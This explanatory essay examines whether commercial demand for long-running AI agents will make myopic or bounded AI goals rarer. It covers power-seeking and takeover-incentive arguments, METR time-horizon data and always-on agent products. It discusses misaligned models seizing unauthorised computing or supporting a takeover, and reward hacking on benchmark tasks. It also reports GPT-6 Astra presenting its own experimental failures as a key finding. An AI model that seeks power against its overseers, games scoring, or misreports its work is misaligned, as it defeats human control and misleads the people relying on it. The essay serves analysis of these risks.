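# Will Commercial Demand for Long-Running AI Agents Make Short-Sighted AI Goals Rarer?

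## What are myopic and bounded goals, and why might long-running agents make them rarer?

In AI safety research, a myopic goal concerns only near-term outcomes, such as the end of the current task. A bounded goal is limited in scope or amount, so a system can achieve it fully and have nothing left to pursue. Developers cannot yet choose exactly which goals an AI model ends up with, and researchers call a model misaligned when it has goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned model has fewer reasons to resist human control if its goals are short-sighted or easily satisfied. AI companies now sell systems that work for hours or days without human intervention, and some researchers expect demand for these systems to favour models that look further ahead.

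A street musician who wants as many coins as possible before dark has a myopic goal. It covers only today, but no number of coins would be enough. A couple who want to pay off their mortgage in twenty years have a bounded goal. It is far off, but once they make the last payment there is nothing more to achieve. So a goal can be short-term and unlimited, or long-term and easily satisfied.

Writers on the subject often don't separate the two properties. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, contrast open-ended goals such as maximising pleasure, which have no limits in time or space, with closed-ended ones such as having fun tonight. But having fun tonight has a deadline but no limit on how much fun to have. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might fake good behaviour to gain power, contrasts a model that maximises paperclips across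 all time and space with one that makes between three and five paperclips before 5 pm today. These two goals differ in both properties. A goal can also sound modest but have no end point. For example, a model that wants one number in a database never to change has a reason to guard that database indefinitely.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

An AI agent is a system that works towards an objective over many steps, checking the results as it goes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a person states an objective in plain language, a language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) draws up a plan, and the surrounding software, called the scaffold, carries it out, with corrections as results come in. Saying that such a system "wants" or "cares about" an outcome is shorthand for saying that outcomes of that kind guide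 its choices across many situations.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic check or a human rater gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. An episode is the period over which an action's consequences can affect the reward the model gets for it. Carlsmith gives a month as an example of a long episode, where the reward for an action would depend on what that action had caused a full month later.

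*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a toy case in which pressing a button earns an agent one point in the current episode but loses it ten points in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode presses the button every time, while one that also considers the next episode leaves it alone. The post also distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. Rewards confined to one episode might produce a model that cares about nothing later, but they do not guarantee it, because the reward used in training does not by itself determine what the model ends up pursuing.

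### Why a longer view makes power more useful

People usually worry about far-sighted AI because of instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals. Money, information and staying in operation are useful whether an agent wants to cure a disease or collect stamps. Tarsney traces the idea to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and notes that most of the proposed intermediate goals are forms of power. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals might therefore still predict that it will seek power.

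Power usually works like an investment, though, with the costs early and the returns late. Suppose that an agent could seize some computing capacity that its operators had not given it. Doing so costs the agent 10 units of whatever it values today, and yields 1 unit a day from day 30 onwards, without end. Let *d* be the agent's daily discount factor, the weight it puts on a unit tomorrow relative to a unit today. At *d* = 0.9, a unit tomorrow counts for 0.9, a unit the day after for 0.81, and so on. The benefit of seizing the capacity, seen from today, is

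*d*³⁰ + *d*³¹ + *d*³² + … = *d*³⁰ / (1 − *d*).

At a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to about 0.4 units, far less than the 10 units the agent gives up. At 0.99, it comes to about 74. The two agents give tomorrow similar weight, but the first gives day 30 about 4% of today's weight and the second gives it 74%. The agent breaks even at a discount factor of about 0.965. An agent that cares only about the next five days gets no benefit, however large the daily yield. If an agent counts every day equally up to a cut-off and ignores everything after it, the seizure becomes worthwhile once the cut-off passes day 39.

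Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) reached a similar formal result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which studies agents that behave optimally in small artificial worlds. In one of these, the agent can enter a shutdown state that it can never leave, or either of two areas with more places to go. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state collects 1/2 per step on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there collects 2/3. The extra option gives the agent more power. They proved that in worlds with suitable symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep options open. When the discount factor is zero, however, the agent considers only the next state. If rewards are drawn in the same way everywhere, each neighbouring state is equally likely to be the best one, so the agent no longer tends to favour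 states that keep options open.

An agent with a short horizon can still have an incentive to seize power. If the seizure in the example required giving up 3 units and brought returns from tomorrow, the five-day agent would end up 2 units ahead. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which extends this mathematics, suggests that greedy agents might tend to accumulate short-term power and patient ones long-term power. Myopia therefore gives less protection when a system can put power to use quickly, as a more capable system could. Carlsmith's illustration assumes that no AI takeover will be feasible for at least six months. A reward-seeker, a model whose aim is the reward itself, then has no reason to support a takeover if its episodes are shorter than that. It does have a reason to report another system's plot if doing so would earn it reward within the episode.

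Bounded goals also weaken the motive, because an agent that already has all the units it needs gains nothing from more, even at a discount factor of 0.99. It may still want insurance against failure, though. Carlsmith points out that a model asked only to solve a maths problem correctly could, under intense enough optimisation, use huge computing resources to check its answer again and again. Tarsney similarly distinguishes "hard to please" agents, which want the power to bring about a few excellent outcomes, from "easy to please" agents, which mainly want protection against a few terrible ones.

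*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems, compares bounded goals to human hunger. Most people with enough to eat do not steal food, but almost anyone would if there were no other way to get it. A bounded goal is therefore reassuring only while someone is meeting it. In the post's example, developers reliably give a model 99% of the value it could get from the thing it wants, and it wants nothing else they would object to. The model then has no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeds 0.99 multiplied by its confidence that the developers will deliver that value. At 90% confidence the threshold is about 89%, which is still hard to reach for any system that is not vastly stronger than its overseers.

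### Does useful power get pursued?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this line of argument moves from a claim about goals to a claim about conduct. The first claim, Goal Realization, is that certain things, including power, would raise the chance of achieving many different goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents would pursue those things. Thorstad argues that the step from the first to the second needs its own defence, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. For example, money would help Thorstad with many projects, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, since Thorstad also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The case for an AI catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that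 agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

Thorstad also doubts that theorems like Turner's close the gap. If the shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is an easy fix for the whole problem, or we learn little about what a real system will do by counting reward functions. Thorstad prefers the second conclusion because training does not assign values at random. The number of possible value systems that favour a crime, for example, is little evidence of how likely anyone is to hold one.

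The discounting example is open to the same objection, because the agent in it values only one thing. If the patient agent also has an aversion, worth 100 units, to taking what the operators did not offer, it leaves the capacity alone, because the 74 units of benefit are less than the 110 units it would lose. The delayed payoff gives the five-day agent no motive to take the capacity, so it needs no other value to restrain it. The patient agent does have a motive, so its good conduct depends on the strength of its other values, and this dependence grows with its patience. At a discount factor of 0.999, the benefit is about 970 units, which far outweighs an aversion that was more than sufficient at 0.99, unless the agent treats the aversion as a rule it will not break for any benefit.

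Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer a similar objection from another philosopher by arguing that a sufficiently superior AI would find disempowering humanity both easy and very useful, and that extreme power would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate power. Their reply depends heavily on the AI being that superior. Tarsney reaches the more conditional conclusion that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and may predict little in a world of many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky. Thorstad, by contrast, is reassured by language models' moral understanding, and reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. However, a refusal in a chat is weak evidence of how an agent would behave after days of unsupervised work.

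### The argument as a chain

If far-sighted goals do carry more risk, it matters whether the market will make them more common. Joe Carlsmith gave an early version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith thought that myopia might well help with safety, but saw two problems with relying on it. People and institutions have long-term objectives, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments, and competition will push them to automate the pursuit of those objectives more and more fully. And some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with many sequential steps, seem likely to produce non-myopic models by default. Spelled out, the argument has five links:

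1. Buyers want AI that can do long stretches of work autonomously.
2. Developers build systems for that work and train models to do it.
3. The training exposes models to the longer-run consequences of their actions.
4. Models come to care about the longer run.
5. Myopic goals become a smaller share of the goals that AI systems have.

Each link can fail even if the ones before it hold. If every link had an 80% chance of holding given the previous one, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. Buyers might be satisfied with people supervising a series of short AI jobs, leaving developers little reason to train for long ones. Carlsmith notes that even a company that does train for long work can't sensibly train a model to raise next year's profits by running many year-long episodes, because there isn't enough time. The company might instead put a model trained on short episodes into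 a scaffold, or reward it according to someone's forecast of the long-run result. The fourth link is the least direct, because a month-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the month after. A beyond-episode goal, which concerns outcomes too late to affect the current reward, would have to arise in some other way.

Bounded goals need a separate argument, since long work can have a definite end. Moving a company's records to a new database may take weeks, but the task ends once the records are moved. "Increase our profits" has no stopping point, even if an agent pursues it for only an afternoon. Demand for open-ended objectives like this, rather than for long tasks, would tend to make bounded goals rarer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the incentives to build systems with open-ended goals are strong, but they cite earlier theoretical work for this and offer no evidence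 about what customers buy.

### Five lengths and three ways of counting

The argument seems persuasive largely because "long" can mean at least five different things. The figures in the table describe a hypothetical agent that moves companies' payrolls to new software.

| Length | What it measures | The payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | The length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, that an AI finishes at a stated success rate | Two weeks, at 50% success |
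| Run length | The clock time of one continuous stretch of work | Nine hours |
| Episode length | The stretch of behaviour in training whose consequences can affect the reward for it | Four hours |
| Memory span | How long the agent's stored notes last and carry over into later runs | One year |
| Goal horizon | How far into the future the outcomes lie that the system cares about | The end of the current run |

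This combination is consistent. The agent works faster than a person, so it can do two weeks of expert labour in nine hours. Its developers trained it on shorter jobs, but it can handle longer ones. It keeps notes for a year because customers come back with questions, though none of its goals concern what happens to those customers. Similarly, a bricklayer paid by the day can help build a cathedral that takes a century. The best-known measurements, from the independent evaluator METR, are of task horizon. Inferring a rising goal horizon from a rising task horizon requires evidence about how one leads to the other.

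"Rarer" also needs defining, because it could refer to the share of models, of running copies, or of autonomous working hours. Suppose there are ten models, eight of them with myopic goals, and a thousand copies are running at a given moment. Nine hundred are copies of the myopic models, mostly answering questions, and each does one hour of autonomous work a day. The other hundred are copies of the two far-sighted models, and each does twenty hours. Myopic goals then account for 80% of models and 90% of running copies, but only 31% of autonomous working hours. Demand for long-running agents could quickly reduce the share of hours without changing the share of models.

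For the risk of losing control, the share of autonomous work is probably the most informative of the three, since a system has the most room to act on its goals when it is unsupervised. Shares can also mislead, because the number of far-sighted copies can grow while their share shrinks if the whole market grows faster. The three counts are also more closely linked than in the invented market, because companies often sell the same model for quick questions and for long projects. If training for the projects did lengthen that model's goal horizon, every copy answering quick questions could have the longer horizon too.

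## How long are the tasks AI agents can finish, and how fast is that growing?

The best-known evidence that AI can take on longer work comes from METR, which reported in November 2026 that the newest models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. It also reported that the length of task models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same models do much worse on the messier work that companies give them.

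### How METR measures a task horizon

METR first times how long people take to do each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of 2 hours and 8 hours give the task a human time of 4 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a task of about eight hours, in which the programmer writes custom code for graphics chips to handle trade executions without breaking any existing functions.

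Each task has to be a coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task, since each repair may expose another fault that people can understand only if they know what was tried before.

METR then gives the tasks to an AI agent, running it six times on each, and a program scores every attempt. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, give an equation for the curve that is equivalent to

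ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*).

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success.

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that the 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Those two points imply a *β* of about 0.57, so the odds of success shrink by a little over 40% each time the task length doubles. On this curve, GPT-5 has about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 9% chance of completing a forty-hour one. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because estimating them would require many more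 very short tasks.

Among tasks as long as its 50% horizon, an agent may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. A customer can therefore learn which long jobs an agent handles well and give it those, even if its average success rate is poor.

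### Growth since 2019

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, the earliest model, could manage only tasks that take a person about two seconds. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On this version, the horizon had doubled about every 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023.

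The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited the news site The Information and reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

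The table converts each doubling time into a yearly growth rate. The last column shows how long it would take task length to grow from a 40-hour working week to a 167-hour working month at that rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 40 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, Time Horizon 1.1 with older estimates for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 months |
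| Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7 times | 9 months |
| Models since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times | 6 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times | 7 to 8 months |

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from changes to the test. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old task suite and 131 days on the new one, even though mostly the same models were measured on both. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the line between them. But Time Horizon 1.1 also shows faster growth in later years, so the change of tasks does not explain all of the acceleration.

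Nguyen and Fithian identify a different problem with comparing points on the chart. Using results from 26 models, they estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared that with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This problem mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, their method and METR's give nearly the same curves, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

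### From a working week to a working month

Going from a 50% horizon of 40 hours to a month-long one of 167 hours takes about 2.1 doublings (log₂(167/40)). At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take between seven and eight months, until around July 2027. Understanding AI had projected month-long tasks in 2028, using the older rate of six or seven months per doubling.

A customer who wanted a month's work done reliably would wait longer. If the newest models have the same ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons as GPT-5, a 40-hour horizon at a 50% success rate corresponds to about 7 hours at 80%. Reaching 167 hours at 80% would then take about 4.5 doublings, or 16 months. METR has found that the two horizons grow at similar rates, which is some reason to expect the ratio to persist.

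These dates come from extending the trend, which doesn't explain why the growth should continue. METR estimates each model's horizon separately, without using its release date, and the exponential appears only when someone plots the horizons against time. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that METR's tasks went up to only about 30 hours, and that longer tasks don't necessarily get harder for AI at the same rate. Horizons could jump if difficulty levels off beyond a week, or stall if it climbs steeply.

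People who know the data well have made poor forecasts from it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. The long-run trend implied less than 20 hours. By March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too low. By November, the longest reported horizon was around a working week, though it was measured on a different set of tasks.

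A predicted slowdown has not happened so far either. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth would fall back to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing power spent on AI. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still almost exactly tenfold growth a year. The reasoning may still prove right, since companies cannot keep increasing one part of their spending faster than the total.

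### How solid are the longest measurements?

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and relied on estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that human times in the November suite are mostly estimates too, which is understandable because paying several experts to spend a week or more on the same problem is expensive. "A working week" is therefore partly a judgement about how long the work would take.

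Uncertainty also grows when models solve nearly everything in the suite. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite then contained 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra counted 14 that Opus 4.6 solved at least some of the time, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update address this problem, though it is less certain how long those tasks take humans.

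*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times matter. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the latest growth rate, the same error would move the date of a month-long horizon by a little over four months either way. METR's data did not allow a test of whether stronger programmers tended to attempt the harder tasks. If they did, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

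An agent can get a passing score without doing the intended work, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of it with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide which results to change. Those decisions can matter a good deal when few tasks lie near a model's limit. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, noted that only 14 tasks fell in the range that then separated the leading models, so one or two extra successes raised a model's horizon considerably. Reviewers could therefore lower a horizon just as easily by disallowing one or two successes.

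According to the same critique, most of those 14 tasks were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems. AI companies were already training their models on both for commercial reasons, so progress on these tasks may be faster than progress elsewhere. This is mild evidence for the argument about demand, because it suggests that capabilities grow fastest where companies see a market.

### How do agents do on ordinary work?

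METR's original tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Most jobs have none of these features. Workers rely on past conversations and familiarity with a project, and often nobody can say for certain whether the result is good. METR compares a two-hour task in its suite to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer, and says an experienced employee who knew the project could do it faster.

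The November update tried to cover work that requires more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had still improved at evaluation design. METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. METR does not yet have enough tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving on them.

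OpenAI reported a similar gap in November 2026, saying that its models did worse on work its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to check. The models succeeded on 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. For comparison, a model with a 40-hour horizon, whose success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does, should succeed on about 89% of three-hour tasks in METR's suite. This comparison assumes that OpenAI's hours measure human working time.

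The most sweeping criticism comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026). Naam used internal data that OpenAI and Google had published to estimate 80% horizons on real work, and got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. He compared these with horizons for the same models inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Those were roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. They are close to the 7 hours that a 40-hour horizon would imply at 80% on GPT-5's slope, so the comparison does seem to reflect a real difference between benchmark tasks and company work.

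Naam's larger ratios are weaker evidence against METR. One comparison uses an inferred 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which gives a 133-fold gap for OpenAI and a 177-fold gap for Google. That horizon is almost four times the 7 hours implied by METR's November result, so much of the extra gap probably comes from the extrapolation. Naam's finding about growth is more troubling. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend would suggest. If that continues, benchmark horizons could reach a month while the tasks customers can safely leave to an agent remain much shorter.

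An agent's 80% horizon on real work also depends on how many of the tasks are possible. Suppose a quarter of the research tasks employees delegate cannot succeed, because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. A perfect agent would then complete only 75% of them and have no 80% horizon. Naam discusses impossible tasks in an addendum. Because of them, 50% horizons are a safer basis for comparison. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of just under three hours, perhaps a fourteenth of the 40 hours on METR's suite. That gap is still large, but smaller than any of Naam's ratios.

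Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoided the difficulty of choosing representative tasks by testing models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) judged six leading models by the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but even their work would have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. By November newer models were available, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six in that round met the employee standard either.

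Epoch's test may understate progress over time, because Epoch drops tasks once AI can do them. It removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and now partly automates that step. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Cotra noted a similar contrast in much longer projects. By early 2026, agents had built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) from very precise specifications, though such projects would take a person weeks or months, far beyond the agents' measured horizons.

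Because of this unevenness, demand for long autonomous work is likely to appear first in tasks whose results a program can check. A customer can leave an agent alone on such a task for a long time and reject the work if it fails. When only an expert can tell good work from bad, a mistake on the first day can spoil everything that follows, so the customer has reason to check in often. So far, most of the evidence for week-long tasks comes from work that a program can check.

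### What a task horizon leaves out

METR says that a task horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Conversely, an agent could run for a month while doing only very short tasks, such as forwarding each invoice that arrives in an inbox.

According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents (2026)*, another reanalysis of METR's data, success curves also cannot show how the risk of failure changes during a task, although repeated runs can. An agent that often misunderstands its instructions at the start could have the same horizon as one that gradually loses track of its work, but only the second has a particular problem with sustained work.

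A model's time horizon also doesn't show how long its training episodes were or what goals it has. Each row of the data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed records the model, the task, the run number, how long the task takes a human, and whether the attempt succeeded. Suppose one model aims only to pass the final check, and another aims to write software that people will still be using in ten years. If they succeed and fail on the same runs, METR will report the same horizon for both.

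## What long-running agents are companies building, and how widely are they used?

AI companies are building agents to take on research and software projects that would take a person days or weeks, and several already sell agents that stay on call indefinitely. Most use is far shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped and a person could respond. A few much longer runs may still account for a large share of agents' total computing.

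Companies use "long-running" loosely. *Long-running Agents*, a post by the software engineer Addy Osmani, notes that long tasks, long runs and lasting memory blur together in practice, but they require different things of a model. For example, keeping a process going for days depends mostly on the scaffold, which may call the model thousands of times.

### What have developers shipped and promised?

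In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, its chief executive, set the deadlines for both systems in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes the eventual aim as "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that work indefinitely and coherently, as people do.

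"A few days" here is how long a person would need, so the intern does not necessarily work alone for days. Over the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished 35% of tasks of that length with no human help in October, up from 13% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Planning was a minimal part of agents' work at OpenAI, and eWeek describes people deciding what needs doing while several agents work on bounded pieces of it.

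In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it plans to give its Claude models increasingly open-ended assignments, have them work independently for extended periods and eventually run millions of copies at once, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Franzen describes assignments that last weeks. Anthropic calls these systems Virtual Collaborators in the filing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Its existing products of this kind are Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which reads files and operates ordinary office applications. The company also warns investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous systems.

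The promise of "open-ended" assignments is the part relevant to bounded goals, but it is still something the company hopes to achieve, and the company has a financial interest in attracting buyers for its shares.

Anthropic and OpenAI also want long-running agents for their own research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. OpenAI's automated researcher has the same purpose. Both companies would therefore have a reason to train models for long research projects even if their customers wanted only short jobs.

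Other companies sell agents that start work without a prompt. *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (Dimache, 2026) lists products launched or significantly updated in 2026, including Google's Gemini Spark, Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot, Amazon Quick and Meta Muse. These agents have their own computing resources and access to a user's email, calendar and files, and some can spend money. They may be available at all hours but do very little work in a day.

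### How an always-on agent works

An always-on agent is inactive most of the time. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes a repeating cycle. An event wakes the agent, which opens a session (the transcript of its messages and actions). The agent completes the task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Each cycle is one run, and between runs the agent uses no tokens, the units of text that customers pay for.

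Five pieces of ordinary software make this possible: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. For example, if an agent handles late deliveries for a furniture shop, a customer's complaint goes into the event inbox, a durable list in a database. A separate program reads the list and starts the agent. If messages went straight to the agent, two that arrived together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose a message.

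Timers start the agent even when nothing has happened, for instance at eight each morning to check whether yesterday's sofas arrived. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) reported that Anthropic added scheduled runs to Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents, in June 2026. Memory carries notes from one run to the next, so a refund the agent promised a customer on Tuesday is still in its notes on Friday. The full record can outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a design that stores the session separately.

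Permissions determine what the agent may do on its own. The shop might let it apologise freely but require a manager's approval for any refund over £50. Anthropic's June release also included a vault for keys to other services, which lets an agent use a key without seeing it. Finally, the outbox delivers the agent's work, such as an apology to the customer or a refund request to the manager.

A product that lasts for months can therefore consist entirely of short runs. If the shop's agent wakes 20 times a day for three minutes each time, then in 180 days it makes 3,600 runs and works for 180 hours, about 4% of the time. Each run needs to deal only with the current message, because the timers and stored notes keep the longer job going. *Long-running agents*, written for developers by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, similarly calls agents that last for months "durable identities,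 not always-on processes", and recommends the company's function for keeping an agent awake only for work measured in minutes. So the lifespan of such a product is poor evidence about how far ahead its model looks.

Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in always-on agents partly to models' better judgement about when to check in with a user, and partly to falling costs. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than its predecessor, Opus 5, on one long-horizon coding benchmark, compared with 40% less on typical workloads.

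Some of the difference could come from a higher success rate, since the cost of a solved task includes the failed attempts. Suppose an attempt used to cost $10 and a quarter of attempts succeeded, so each solved task cost $40. If an attempt now costs $6 and 68% succeed, a solved task costs about $8.80, which is 78% less, even though each attempt is only 40% cheaper. This kind of saving can be larger on long tasks because models used to fail them more often. The 78% figure comes from a single benchmark that the seller picked, so the cost of other long jobs may have fallen less.

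### Why would buyers pay for longer runs?

Before any of these products existed, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the market would favour agents. Agents that act on their own would be more efficient and more valuable than tools, which only classify or predict while people approve and carry out every action. In Branwen's view, agents would also be more intelligent, because a system that learns to choose actions can learn to choose what to look up or work out next. Branwen was responding to the proposal that developers could make AI safe by building only tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, also says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it.

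Branwen's economic prediction has held up well. His claim about intelligence is harder to assess, because today's agents owe much of their ability to an earlier stage of training in which they only predict text. Neither claim explains why anyone would want long runs, since an agent can also work in short runs of a minute each. Long runs are valuable because someone has to attend to the agent each time it stops.

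Suppose that each time an agent stops, someone needs five minutes to read its message and restart it. One person can keep three agents busy if they work for ten minutes between stops, or 24 if they work for 115 minutes. The gain shrinks if the person also has to check the results, because a longer run produces more to check. If checking takes one minute for every ten minutes of agent work, the person can manage only about 8 agents with 115-minute runs, and no more than 11 with runs of any length. Once runs are already long, buyers therefore gain more from faster checking than from even longer runs.

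Anthropic's own offices seem to be near that limit. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions there came from agents waiting for a person. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In response, employees have built software to monitor the agents. Customers can also automate part of the checking. Wisedocs, for example, uses a grading feature to compare each of its agent's document reviews with internal guidelines, and the reviews now run 50% faster, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

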